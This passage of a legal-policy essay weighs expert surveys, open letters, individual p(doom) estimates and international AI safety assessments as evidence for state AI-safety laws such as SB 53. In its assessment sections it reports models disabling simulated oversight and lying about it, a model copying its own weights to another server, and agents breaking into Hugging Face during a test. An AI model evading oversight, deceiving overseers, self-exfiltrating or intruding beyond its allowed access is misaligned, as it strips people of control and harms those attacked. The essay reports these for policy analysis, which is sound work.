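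The two questions can have very different answers. A panellist could be certain that 23 percent of the others would choose "rapid" and 77 percent would choose something slower, and still think the rapid scenario itself might have almost no chance. The institute corrected the wording in its report after readers objected. If a committee had already copied the original sentence into a statute's findings, a challenger could have shown that the finding was wrong, much as trial witnesses did with Congress's claims about medical schools in *Gonzales*.

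### Why the experts disagree

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why they disagree about AI risk. Field reports that the experts fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might be unable to control. Many had not encountered basic ideas from AI safety research. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off.

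The experts who knew least about such ideas were the least worried. Supporters of AI laws could use this to argue that many sceptical experts have not studied the question. The survey by Grace and colleagues gives that argument some support. Respondents who had thought more about the subject gave a median of 9 percent on the extinction questions, compared with 5 percent for those who had thought less.

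As in the research on video games and social media, the correlation could reflect reverse causation. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about safety than people who think the worry is silly. There is some evidence that the arguments do change minds. Kestin and Soares found that, at the Harvard talk, 60 percent of the people who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These results show only that the case for worry persuades newcomers, which a false argument could also do.

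Field's survey weakens one use of expert disagreement. If a developer calls a distinguished machine-learning researcher to testify that catastrophe is absurd, the state can ask whether the witness has read the arguments that AI could cause one. The developer can in turn ask the state's witnesses whether they have recently built AI systems.

### Smaller disasters and shorter horizons

Most of the best-known estimates concern extinction. There is much less survey evidence on the smaller disasters that SB 53 also covers, although that evidence is more relevant to what the state would have to defend.

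Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Seventy-three percent of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. That scenario is close to the weapons provision in SB 53, and the majority was much larger than on any of the extinction questions. The answers do not separate likelihood from severity, so a respondent could be extremely concerned about an engineered plague while thinking it very unlikely.

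In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, which Grace's team also describes, 36 percent agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 64 percent disagreed. Only 327 of 6,323 researchers (about 5 percent) took part, so non-response is an even bigger problem in this survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may be the most relevant study for a legislature. It surveyed 272 international experts in late 2025 using a three-round Delphi process, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The panel rated 24 risks, from present-day harms to possible catastrophes. The experts thought that if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such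 as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses.

Those numbers are startling and hard to take at face value. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 85 percent. The risks overlap, so the implied chance is lower, but a judge might reasonably wonder whether the experts had considered their answers together. The financial threshold for a catastrophe is also lower than the word suggests, because unemployment or environmental damage could cost $100 billion without any dramatic event.

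In the Delphi study, unlike the extinction surveys, the experts also rated each risk on the assumption that people took practical steps to reduce it. The number of risks rated above 10 percent then fell from 18 to five. The five included dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks, both of which are among the closest to the risks SB 53 addresses. So the panel thought that precautions in general would help a good deal, but not enough to bring the risks most like those in the state laws below 10 percent.

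### What a legislature could say on this evidence

A legislature could safely find that many AI researchers, including many who are optimistic about the technology, think there is a real chance of catastrophe. The evidence for this is good, since the result holds across several question wordings and three waves of Grace's survey, and among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. SB 53's statement that "there is concern" about catastrophic risk is a weaker claim.

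A finding that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, or 16, or 0.38, would be much harder to defend. Each figure is an accurate report of what some group answered, but no group has a track record showing that its answers about extinction are reliable. The forecasts that can now be checked were mostly wrong about the speed of AI progress, and being right about speed would not have shown who was right about danger. A separate question is how much legal weight a court should give to widespread concern when there is no reliable probability.

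These surveys also provide little evidence about remedies. Grace's team did not ask whether requiring developers to publish safety plans would reduce the danger, and the Delphi experts rated precautions in general rather than any particular statute. A state would need other evidence to show that its law would help.

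## Public statements and individual probability estimates

Survey respondents are usually anonymous, and lawmakers tend to prefer evidence from named people. Lawmakers therefore quote statements signed by many prominent people, or one famous scientist's estimate of the probability of disaster. The signers of a statement endorse the same wording for different reasons, and an individual's estimate looks like a measurement when given as a percentage, even if the speaker meant it as a guess.

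### The 2023 pause letter

On March 22, 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter included the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Someone who answers no doesn't necessarily think that loss of control is likely.

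Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. The letter leaked early and pranksters added false names, so the institute tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Its website now shows 31,810 signatures.

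For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed, and 37 replied. The respondents wanted companies to slow down, or regulators and the public to pay attention. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter.

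The sample was small and self-selected, so it can't show how many other signatories felt the same way. It does show that signing the pause letter is poor evidence that a person expects a catastrophe. Signing is better evidence that the person thought AI companies were moving too fast, as everyone who replied did.

### One sentence about extinction

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a "global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. No leaders of Meta, where Yann LeCun then worked, had signed.

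*AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn*, in The New York Times, reports that the organisers first showed the sentence to a few well-known experts, including Hinton, and that it then reached the AI companies, where some employees signed. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told the newspaper that listing 30 proposed remedies would have diluted the message.

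The statement's brevity helped the center collect an impressive list of signatories, but it left legislatures with little to use. The sentence implies that the risk is above zero but gives no probability, date or remedy. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it sincerely, because an event that kills everyone deserves attention even at those odds.

At least one signatory, the security researcher Bruce Schneier, rejected the claim about extinction that made headlines. He wrote two days later, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction". In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, which he considered serious but no reason to panic. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, guessed that most signatories thought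 runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. Schneier agreed with them.

### Calls for a prohibition and for a way to slow down

The Future of Life Institute went further on October 22, 2025. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Bloomberg covered the statement that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

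Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. The institute's pages have given totals of 71,390 and 134,015 signatures, presumably on different dates. No head of an AI company had signed as of October 2025, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* The long, varied list is good evidence of political support, but most signatories have no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a superintelligent system.

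Russell, a leading signatory, softened the request, saying it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Taken literally, though, the statement would keep the prohibition in force for as long as scientists disagreed. In *Playboy*, by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled that the speaker prevails when the evidence is evenly balanced.

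On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 of them soon signed. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi thought the wording let people sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face".

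"Pacing the Frontier" makes the factual claim that there is a "real risk" of AI progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the results. Many of the signatories work with models that outsiders have never seen, so their opinion carries some weight. In an early tally that Zvi reproduced, signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Of the first 1,134 signatories, 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. A state could not call the anonymous signatories as witnesses, and the list doesn't show what employees who didn't sign think.

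A committee could easily overcount the experts behind these texts. Bengio signed the pause letter, the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement, and has also given a personal estimate. A committee that treated these as four separate pieces of evidence would be counting one scientist four times.

### What the numbers refer to

Personal estimates seem more precise than public statements, but they often describe different events. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes an estimate that Bengio gave in 2023. Hinton gave his in a BBC radio interview, according to NDTV's *'Godfather Of AI' Warns Tech Could Wipe Out Humanity*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his at a conference covered by Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Fortune (2026) quoted a post by Evan Hubinger,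 who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and LeCun's view appeared in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Person | Date | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None quoted |
| Hinton | December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None quoted |
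| Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| LeCun | Quoted in September 2026 | No number; "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "Doom", not defined | None quoted |

Only Hinton and Hubinger were clearly talking about the same event, and Hinton's estimate covered a period three times as long. Hubinger also rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026). He worried that AI might soon start improving itself.

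Hinton has given similar probabilities for different events. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the odds of AI wiping out humanity, he joked that they were between zero and 100 percent and would say only that it was "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote*. Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reported that in a later interview he gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of AI taking control from people, which they could survive. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reported that he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years.

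In 2024 Hinton said that his own estimate of the existential threat was above 50 percent, but that he gave 10 to 20 percent because other people thought the risk was lower. Taking his colleagues' opinions into account is sensible, but it means that his public figure is not independent of their estimates. According to Axios, he also told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability "is really just making a wild guess".

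Press coverage can change the meaning of an expert's estimate, as it did with Amodei's. In July 2023 he put the chance that AI "will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%", according to Fortune (2023). Scher and colleagues quote him giving 10 to 25 percent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity and listed Amodei's 10 to 25 percent as an example. But a war or an engineered plague could be a catastrophe for civilisation and still leave most people alive. A legislator relying on the article would credit Amodei with a forecast of extinction that he had not made in those words.

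Paul Christiano's estimates show how much the definition of "doom" matters. In a 2023 post titled *My views on "doom"*, Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a 20 percent chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity would have irreversibly damaged its future in some way by then. Either figure could be reported as his p(doom). When he announced in September 2026 that he was joining OpenAI to work on safety, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term but gave no number, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026).

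### The reasoning behind a percentage

Two experts who mean the same event by "doom" can give it the same probability for different reasons. Suppose one thinks there is a 20 percent chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 50 percent chance that it would kill everyone if they did. Her estimate of doom is then 10 percent. The other is certain that superintelligence will be built this century but sees only a 10 percent chance that it would kill everyone, so his estimate is also 10 percent. The first might revise her estimate if AI progress sped up, while the second would want to know whether safety research was working.

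*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion in a similar way. One group expects superintelligence to escape human control and probably destroy humanity. Another expects it to stay under control and give whoever builds it overwhelming military power. The third expects AI to take over much of people's work without transforming the world so completely. Members of the second and third groups could all have a low p(doom), but someone in the second might be very worried about AI-designed biological weapons, which SB 53 covers. If a developer called that person as a sceptical witness, the testimony could weaken the developer's case.

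Forecasts about the speed of AI progress mainly affect the first number in the calculation. For example, a researcher who had expected superintelligence in the 2040s might move the date to the early 2030s because AI had improved at mathematics much faster than she predicted. A colleague who saw the same results might keep the later date because he thinks proving theorems is a poor guide to how quickly AI will learn other work.

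Both dates would matter to a legislature deciding how soon to act. But neither would be an estimate of how likely catastrophe is, and it would be a mistake to count the first researcher as another expert warning of danger. Each researcher would also have given a reason that others could examine, which makes a forecast more useful than a percentage alone.

### How the warnings reached lawmakers

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an earlier statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by discussing jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, another witness, then pointed out that Altman had not described his worst fear. When pressed, Altman said that "if this technology goes wrong, it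 can go quite wrong", which left the meaning of his earlier warning vague.

Amodei's testimony in July 2023 was more useful because it gave a forecast that others could check, with a mechanism, a deadline and a stated basis. He told senators that Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside specialists, and that within two or three years AI systems might be able to supply the missing steps for a large-scale attack. In May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give dangerous help of this kind. This partly supports the forecast, but the evidence came from Amodei's own company and did not establish that the model could enable an attack.

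The dispute over California's SB 1047 in 2024 was more open. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support, calling it the bare minimum for effective regulation. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, arguing that it would hurt academic research and open models. Eight California members of Congress asked for a veto, saying there was little scientific evidence for the mass-casualty harms the bill addressed.

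Much of this disagreement was about remedies. Someone could share Hinton's fears and still agree with Li that SB 1047 would harm universities. A court that counted the signatures for and against the bill would therefore learn little about how likely the experts thought a disaster was.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe but wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He asked Li and other specialists to help, and she became one of three leaders of the working group whose report SB 53 cites. For a state defending SB 53, a report co-led by a prominent opponent of the earlier bill is probably better evidence than another letter from its supporters.

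None of the three measures relied on a percentage. SB 1047's findings stated that future AI "may also have the potential" to create new threats to public safety. The findings in SB 53 and New York's act refer to "concern", and neither law sets a minimum probability. A challenger could therefore discredit every public p(doom) estimate without contradicting anything in these texts.

Sponsors of the 2026 federal bills have cited experts mainly in speeches and articles, using phrases such as Schiff's "clear message" and Beyer's "growing chorus of warnings", neither of which comes with a number. Interest rose in September 2026, when a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views and Hubinger publicly supported it. Senator Sanders was soon convening senators for a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks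 containment* (2026). The article also noted that inside an AI company a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as a safety alarm.

Advocates can make the record look more settled than it is. Scher and colleagues argue that there is a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, citing the one-sentence statement, Bengio's and Amodei's estimates, and a survey question about "extremely bad" outcomes. These are all evidence of serious concern, but the people involved were answering four different questions. A legislative finding that they agreed on a 10 percent chance of extinction would be false, like Congress's claim of a medical consensus in *Gonzales*.

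### Guesses in the courtroom

A trial judge would probably not let an expert tell a jury that AI has a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity if the estimate rested only on instinct. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal judges responsible for screening scientific testimony. They may ask whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method is wrong and whether the field accepts it.

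*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) is even closer to the problem with p(doom). Robert Joiner, an electrician with lung cancer, blamed his exposure at work to chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited studies of infant mice given massive doses and studies of workers that did not clearly support the link. The trial judge excluded their opinions, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision. It held that a court need not admit an opinion "connected to existing data only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert" (Latin for "he said it himself"). The experts were qualified and the studies were real, but the gap between the studies and the conclusion was too large.

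Hinton's estimate would be harder to admit in court than Joiner's evidence, because he does not claim to have derived it from data, and his qualifications would not make up for that. A judge might still let him explain how neural networks learn and why their designers cannot fully predict how the networks will behave, since he has spent his career on those questions.

These rules do not bind a legislature. They protect juries from unreliable testimony in disputes between particular parties, often about past events, whereas a legislature makes general laws for the future and may hear from anyone it likes. The *Turner I* plurality wrote that Congress need not compile the kind of record that "an administrative agency or court does". If *Daubert* applied to hearings, legislators could hardly act on a new danger until scientists had a tested method for measuring it.

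The value of an estimate as evidence therefore depends on what it is offered to prove. If a state offers Hinton's 10 to 20 percent to prove that the true probability is in that range, it has little support beyond his word. If it offers the estimate to show that legislators had heard a serious scientist's warning, the number's accuracy matters much less. The estimate then supports a finding that informed people are worried, which is all that SB 53's "concern" requires. But a judge applying *Turner* would still want substantial evidence of the danger itself, and collecting many people's guesses does not measure that danger.

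The legal position changes somewhat when the speaker runs the company that is suing. Courts generally admit an opposing party's own statements, even opinions that the speaker could not have given as an expert. Elon Musk, for example, has called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (quoted by Scher and colleagues). If his company xAI challenged a safety law on the ground that the danger was imaginary, the state could cite that statement against it. It would then be awkward for xAI to argue that no reasonable legislature could have believed Musk, although the statement would not prove him right.

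## International scientific assessments of AI

Surveys and open letters record opinions, usually without the reasons for them. In a scientific assessment, a commissioned panel reviews a field's evidence and states where experts agree and where they don't. A legislature that cites one can therefore point to studies as well as expert opinion. Three groups have produced assessments that could help a state defend an AI law: the team behind the International AI Safety Report, a United Nations panel, and a working group in California.

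### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments meeting at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared account of the science on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the project throughout. An interim version came out in May 2024. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025 and had 96 expert contributors. In autumn 2025, the team published two short "key updates", one on AI's capabilities and one on safeguards. The second full edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), came out in February 2026.

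More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and a consolidated draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. It also went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute, ran the secretariat, but the writers had "full discretion" over the content.

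Governments approve the summaries of the UN's climate panel line by line, whereas no government approved this text. This protects the writers from political bargaining, but it also means a state can't present their conclusions as the agreed position of the countries involved. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of anyone in the writing and advisory groups. Bengio takes ultimate responsibility for the whole text, but a lawyer may not be able to find out which other experts endorse a particular sentence.

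### Which governments took part

Governments showed their support by nominating panel members, which is weaker than endorsing the findings. Thirty countries nominated members for the 2025 edition, as did the UN, the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The countries included China and the United States, which chose a Commerce Department official.

The 29 countries backing the 2026 edition are the same as before, without the United States. Bengio confirmed that the American government had declined to back it. A developer suing an American state would mention this, but declining to back the report does not show that the science is wrong, and researchers from Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped write it.

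The 2026 edition refers to nominees from "over 30 countries and international organisations". The total exceeds 30 only if it includes the three organisations, so a legislature that shortened the phrase to "over 30 countries" would put a small error into its findings.

### How the report records disagreement

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) briefly discussed disagreement among researchers. It described the likelihood of several large-scale risks, including society losing control of AI, as "debated among researchers". It attributed the debate to different expectations about how fast AI would advance, what society would do to limit the risks and whether those steps would work.

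The 2026 edition separates evidence from dispute in more detail, as its treatment of three risks shows.

| Risk | What the writers treat as established | What they treat as uncertain or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out giving novices meaningful help | How far material barriers still stop people who want such weapons |
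| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked attackers already use AI. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software | Whether attackers or defenders will benefit more |
| Loss of control | Models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratories. Current systems cannot cause a loss of control | Whether future systems could or would do so, and how likely that is |

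None of these passages gives a probability of catastrophe. The team worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on numerical forecasts of AI's capabilities, but the section on loss of control does not estimate this probability.

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They say this would require systems that are able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are deployed where they have the opportunity. They report that some experts think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

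The passage cites six sources for the first view and four for the second, but does not estimate how many experts hold each. A judge could not tell from it whether the field is evenly split or one side is a small minority. The surveys are more useful on that question, despite their low response rates.

The laboratory evidence is real but limited. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal to pursue "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. According to the assessment, models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught, and there is "insufficient evidence" to determine whether such behaviour would grow into a loss of control. The video game studies in *Brown* had a similar weakness.

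A state would do better to start with weapons and cyberattacks. Both are in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and experts have narrower disagreements about them. Experts who disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI can still agree that attackers are using it.

### The evidence dilemma

AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may entrench useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for conclusive data may be unprepared when the harm comes.

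The dilemma is a good argument against demanding complete proof, and Justice Kennedy accepted much the same argument in *Turner*. But it is not evidence of danger, because a harmless technology that developed this quickly would pose the same problem. A state would still have to show why it expects AI to cause serious harm. The dilemma also doesn't establish which mistake is worse, since that depends on how bad the harm would be and how much the law costs.

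Disclosure laws partly address the problem of conflicting forecasts. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, an incident-reporting rule will have imposed a relatively small burden, and the absence of serious incidents will help to show that the fear was misplaced. A licensing system would be harder to defend because it could keep useful models off the market, and people might never learn whether those models were safe.

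### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members. They serve three-year terms, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, and do not represent their governments. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its job is to document scientific consensus and disagreement about non-military AI without prescribing policy, and the UN does not review or approve its findings.

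The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on July 1, 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The report covers catastrophic risks and many other subjects, including jobs, education, children's rights and the neglect of most of the world's languages. The panel describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point.

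The members wrote that there are "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. Bengio said similarly at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it improves (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). The lack of a guarantee is weaker than evidence of danger, and it resembles the precautionary standard in the Surgeon General's advisory on social media.

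The UN panel also adopted the evidence dilemma but stressed only the risk of waiting, warning that by the time the evidence exists it "might be too late" to act. A state would probably prefer the panel's version, while a developer would quote the 2026 safety report's warning about entrenching ineffective rules.

The panel's most useful finding for a disclosure law is that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. This supports a duty to publish, because outsiders cannot get the information any other way. But the panel also found that existing governance measures "rarely measure real-world effectiveness", which a developer could cite to argue that nobody knows whether publication makes anyone safer.

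### The brief on the Hugging Face break-in

On September 21, 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a shorter brief about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said the incident combined three factors that researchers had long thought could lead to a loss of control: the agents had a goal that nobody intended, they were able to act on it, and their surroundings let them. He said this had happened "in a real system, not a laboratory".

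Seven months earlier, Bengio's other team had written that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because the brief defines "loss of control" more broadly. Its definition covers any case where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, even if they could easily regain control. OpenAI's agents might meet that definition, but people did stop them, so the incident does not meet the February definition. A legislature that quoted both documents as if they described the same event would be easy to rebut.

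The panel's brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. Its immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they are doing.

### The California working group

The international assessments do not recommend particular laws, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* comes closer to doing so. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Governor Newsom convened the group behind the report after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, and the group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version in June. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote the final version, and Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and the former California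 Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar led the group.

Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) explains that the group used case studies of earlier technologies and industries to develop principles for "evidence-based" legislation. Under these principles, legislators could rely on modelling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as well as on harm that had already happened. In its March draft, the group pointed out that people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

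The example of nuclear weapons shows that a forecast can be reliable without a past disaster. It is less helpful for forecasting loss of control over AI, because physicists understand why a nuclear weapon explodes, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether a future model would try to escape control. It works better for AI-assisted biological weapons, because the damage a pathogen could do is well understood and the main uncertainty is how much the AI would help.

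The abstract of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the group's approach as "trust but verify". The group favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, all of which are in SB 53. The law's findings credit the group with sound principles and repeat, almost word for word, its view that targeted interventions should balance AI's benefits against material risks. The group also supported third-party assessment, but SB 53, unlike the Illinois law, does not require an independent audit.

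The working group's report is some of the best evidence California has about its remedy. Surveys of AI researchers may help show that a danger exists, but the working group gave reasons to think disclosure would help with it. The timing also helps California, because legislators had the final version about three months before the governor signed SB 53. They could also have read the January 2025 international report. The 2026 edition and the UN panel's work came later. Under *Turner II*, California could therefore offer them as confirmation, but it is less clear that they could make up for evidence the legislature lacked.

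### Criticisms of the assessments

A challenger would probably begin by questioning who wrote the assessments. Bengio, who has signed several public warnings about AI, leads both international projects. At least four other members of the UN panel worked on the 2025 safety report. Bommasani and Singer, the lead writers of the California report, have both helped write the international safety report. A court should therefore not count the three assessments as independent confirmation of one another.

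In the reports' defence, their contributors include people who disagree with Bengio. Arvind Narayanan, who had questioned whether avoiding extinction from AI was an urgent priority, was a senior adviser on both full editions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was in both writing groups. Their participation doesn't mean they endorsed the text, but it makes the reports harder to dismiss as the work of one camp. The section on loss of control also gives the reasons for scepticism as well as those for concern.

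Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. The panel's independence from UN review does not resolve this concern, because that independence is from governments rather than donors.

The reports also age quickly. Writing for the 2025 edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, and Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. The 2026 edition reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but by May METR was reporting a figure of just over three hours for a new model.

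The key updates and the UN's thematic briefs are meant to keep the assessments current. In *Turner II*, Justice O'Connor objected to Congress relying on "unquestionably outdated information", and a developer could object to a legislature relying on an old edition for the same reason. So far the delay has mostly helped the states, because the reports have tended to understate what AI can do. But a developer could still argue that an old edition also misses improvements in safeguards.

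Other critics think the assessments focus on the wrong risks. The 2026 edition dropped the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier. Bengio and colleagues reply that the evidence dilemma is most acute where scientists know least, and that the UN panel covers the broader subjects. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) made a similar complaint about the UN panel in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, arguing that the panel's brief on the break-in treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery and neglected ordinary liability.

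That criticism is only partly fair, since the panel did call poor cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It also gives a developer little help, because Tucker and colleagues want companies to be held accountable for what happened, even though they doubt that the agents' goals were the main problem. A court could hardly read their article as evidence that no harm occurred.

Bengio has rejected the charge that AI risk is wholly speculative. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year" and now had empirical evidence. The evidence has grown, as he says, but most of what his team cited in the February edition of its report came from laboratories, and the Hugging Face incident is a stronger example than any in that edition.

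### One report, cited by both sides

If California used the 2026 edition to defend SB 53 against a developer's challenge, its lawyers would quote the finding that managing a loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation". The developer's lawyers would quote another finding from the same list of key points, that current systems are not at a level that would enable a loss of control. Each side could also quote half of the sentence saying that some experts consider the danger implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention.

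A respected report that presents both views helps the state under *Turner*, because it helps to show that a reasonable legislature could have accepted either. Under strict scrutiny, the same report helps the developer, who can argue that the state's own best source leaves the likelihood of the harm unresolved. The state cannot easily disown the passages that hurt its case, because the report's candour in including them makes it credible.

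A legislature could reduce this problem by citing the report only for what it establishes. A finding that international scientists have concluded that AI threatens humanity would be false, and a developer could disprove it by quoting the report's next paragraph. A developer would find it much harder to use the report against a finding that attackers already use AI and that several developers could not rule out their systems helping a novice build a weapon.

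## How courts have used the IPCC's climate assessments

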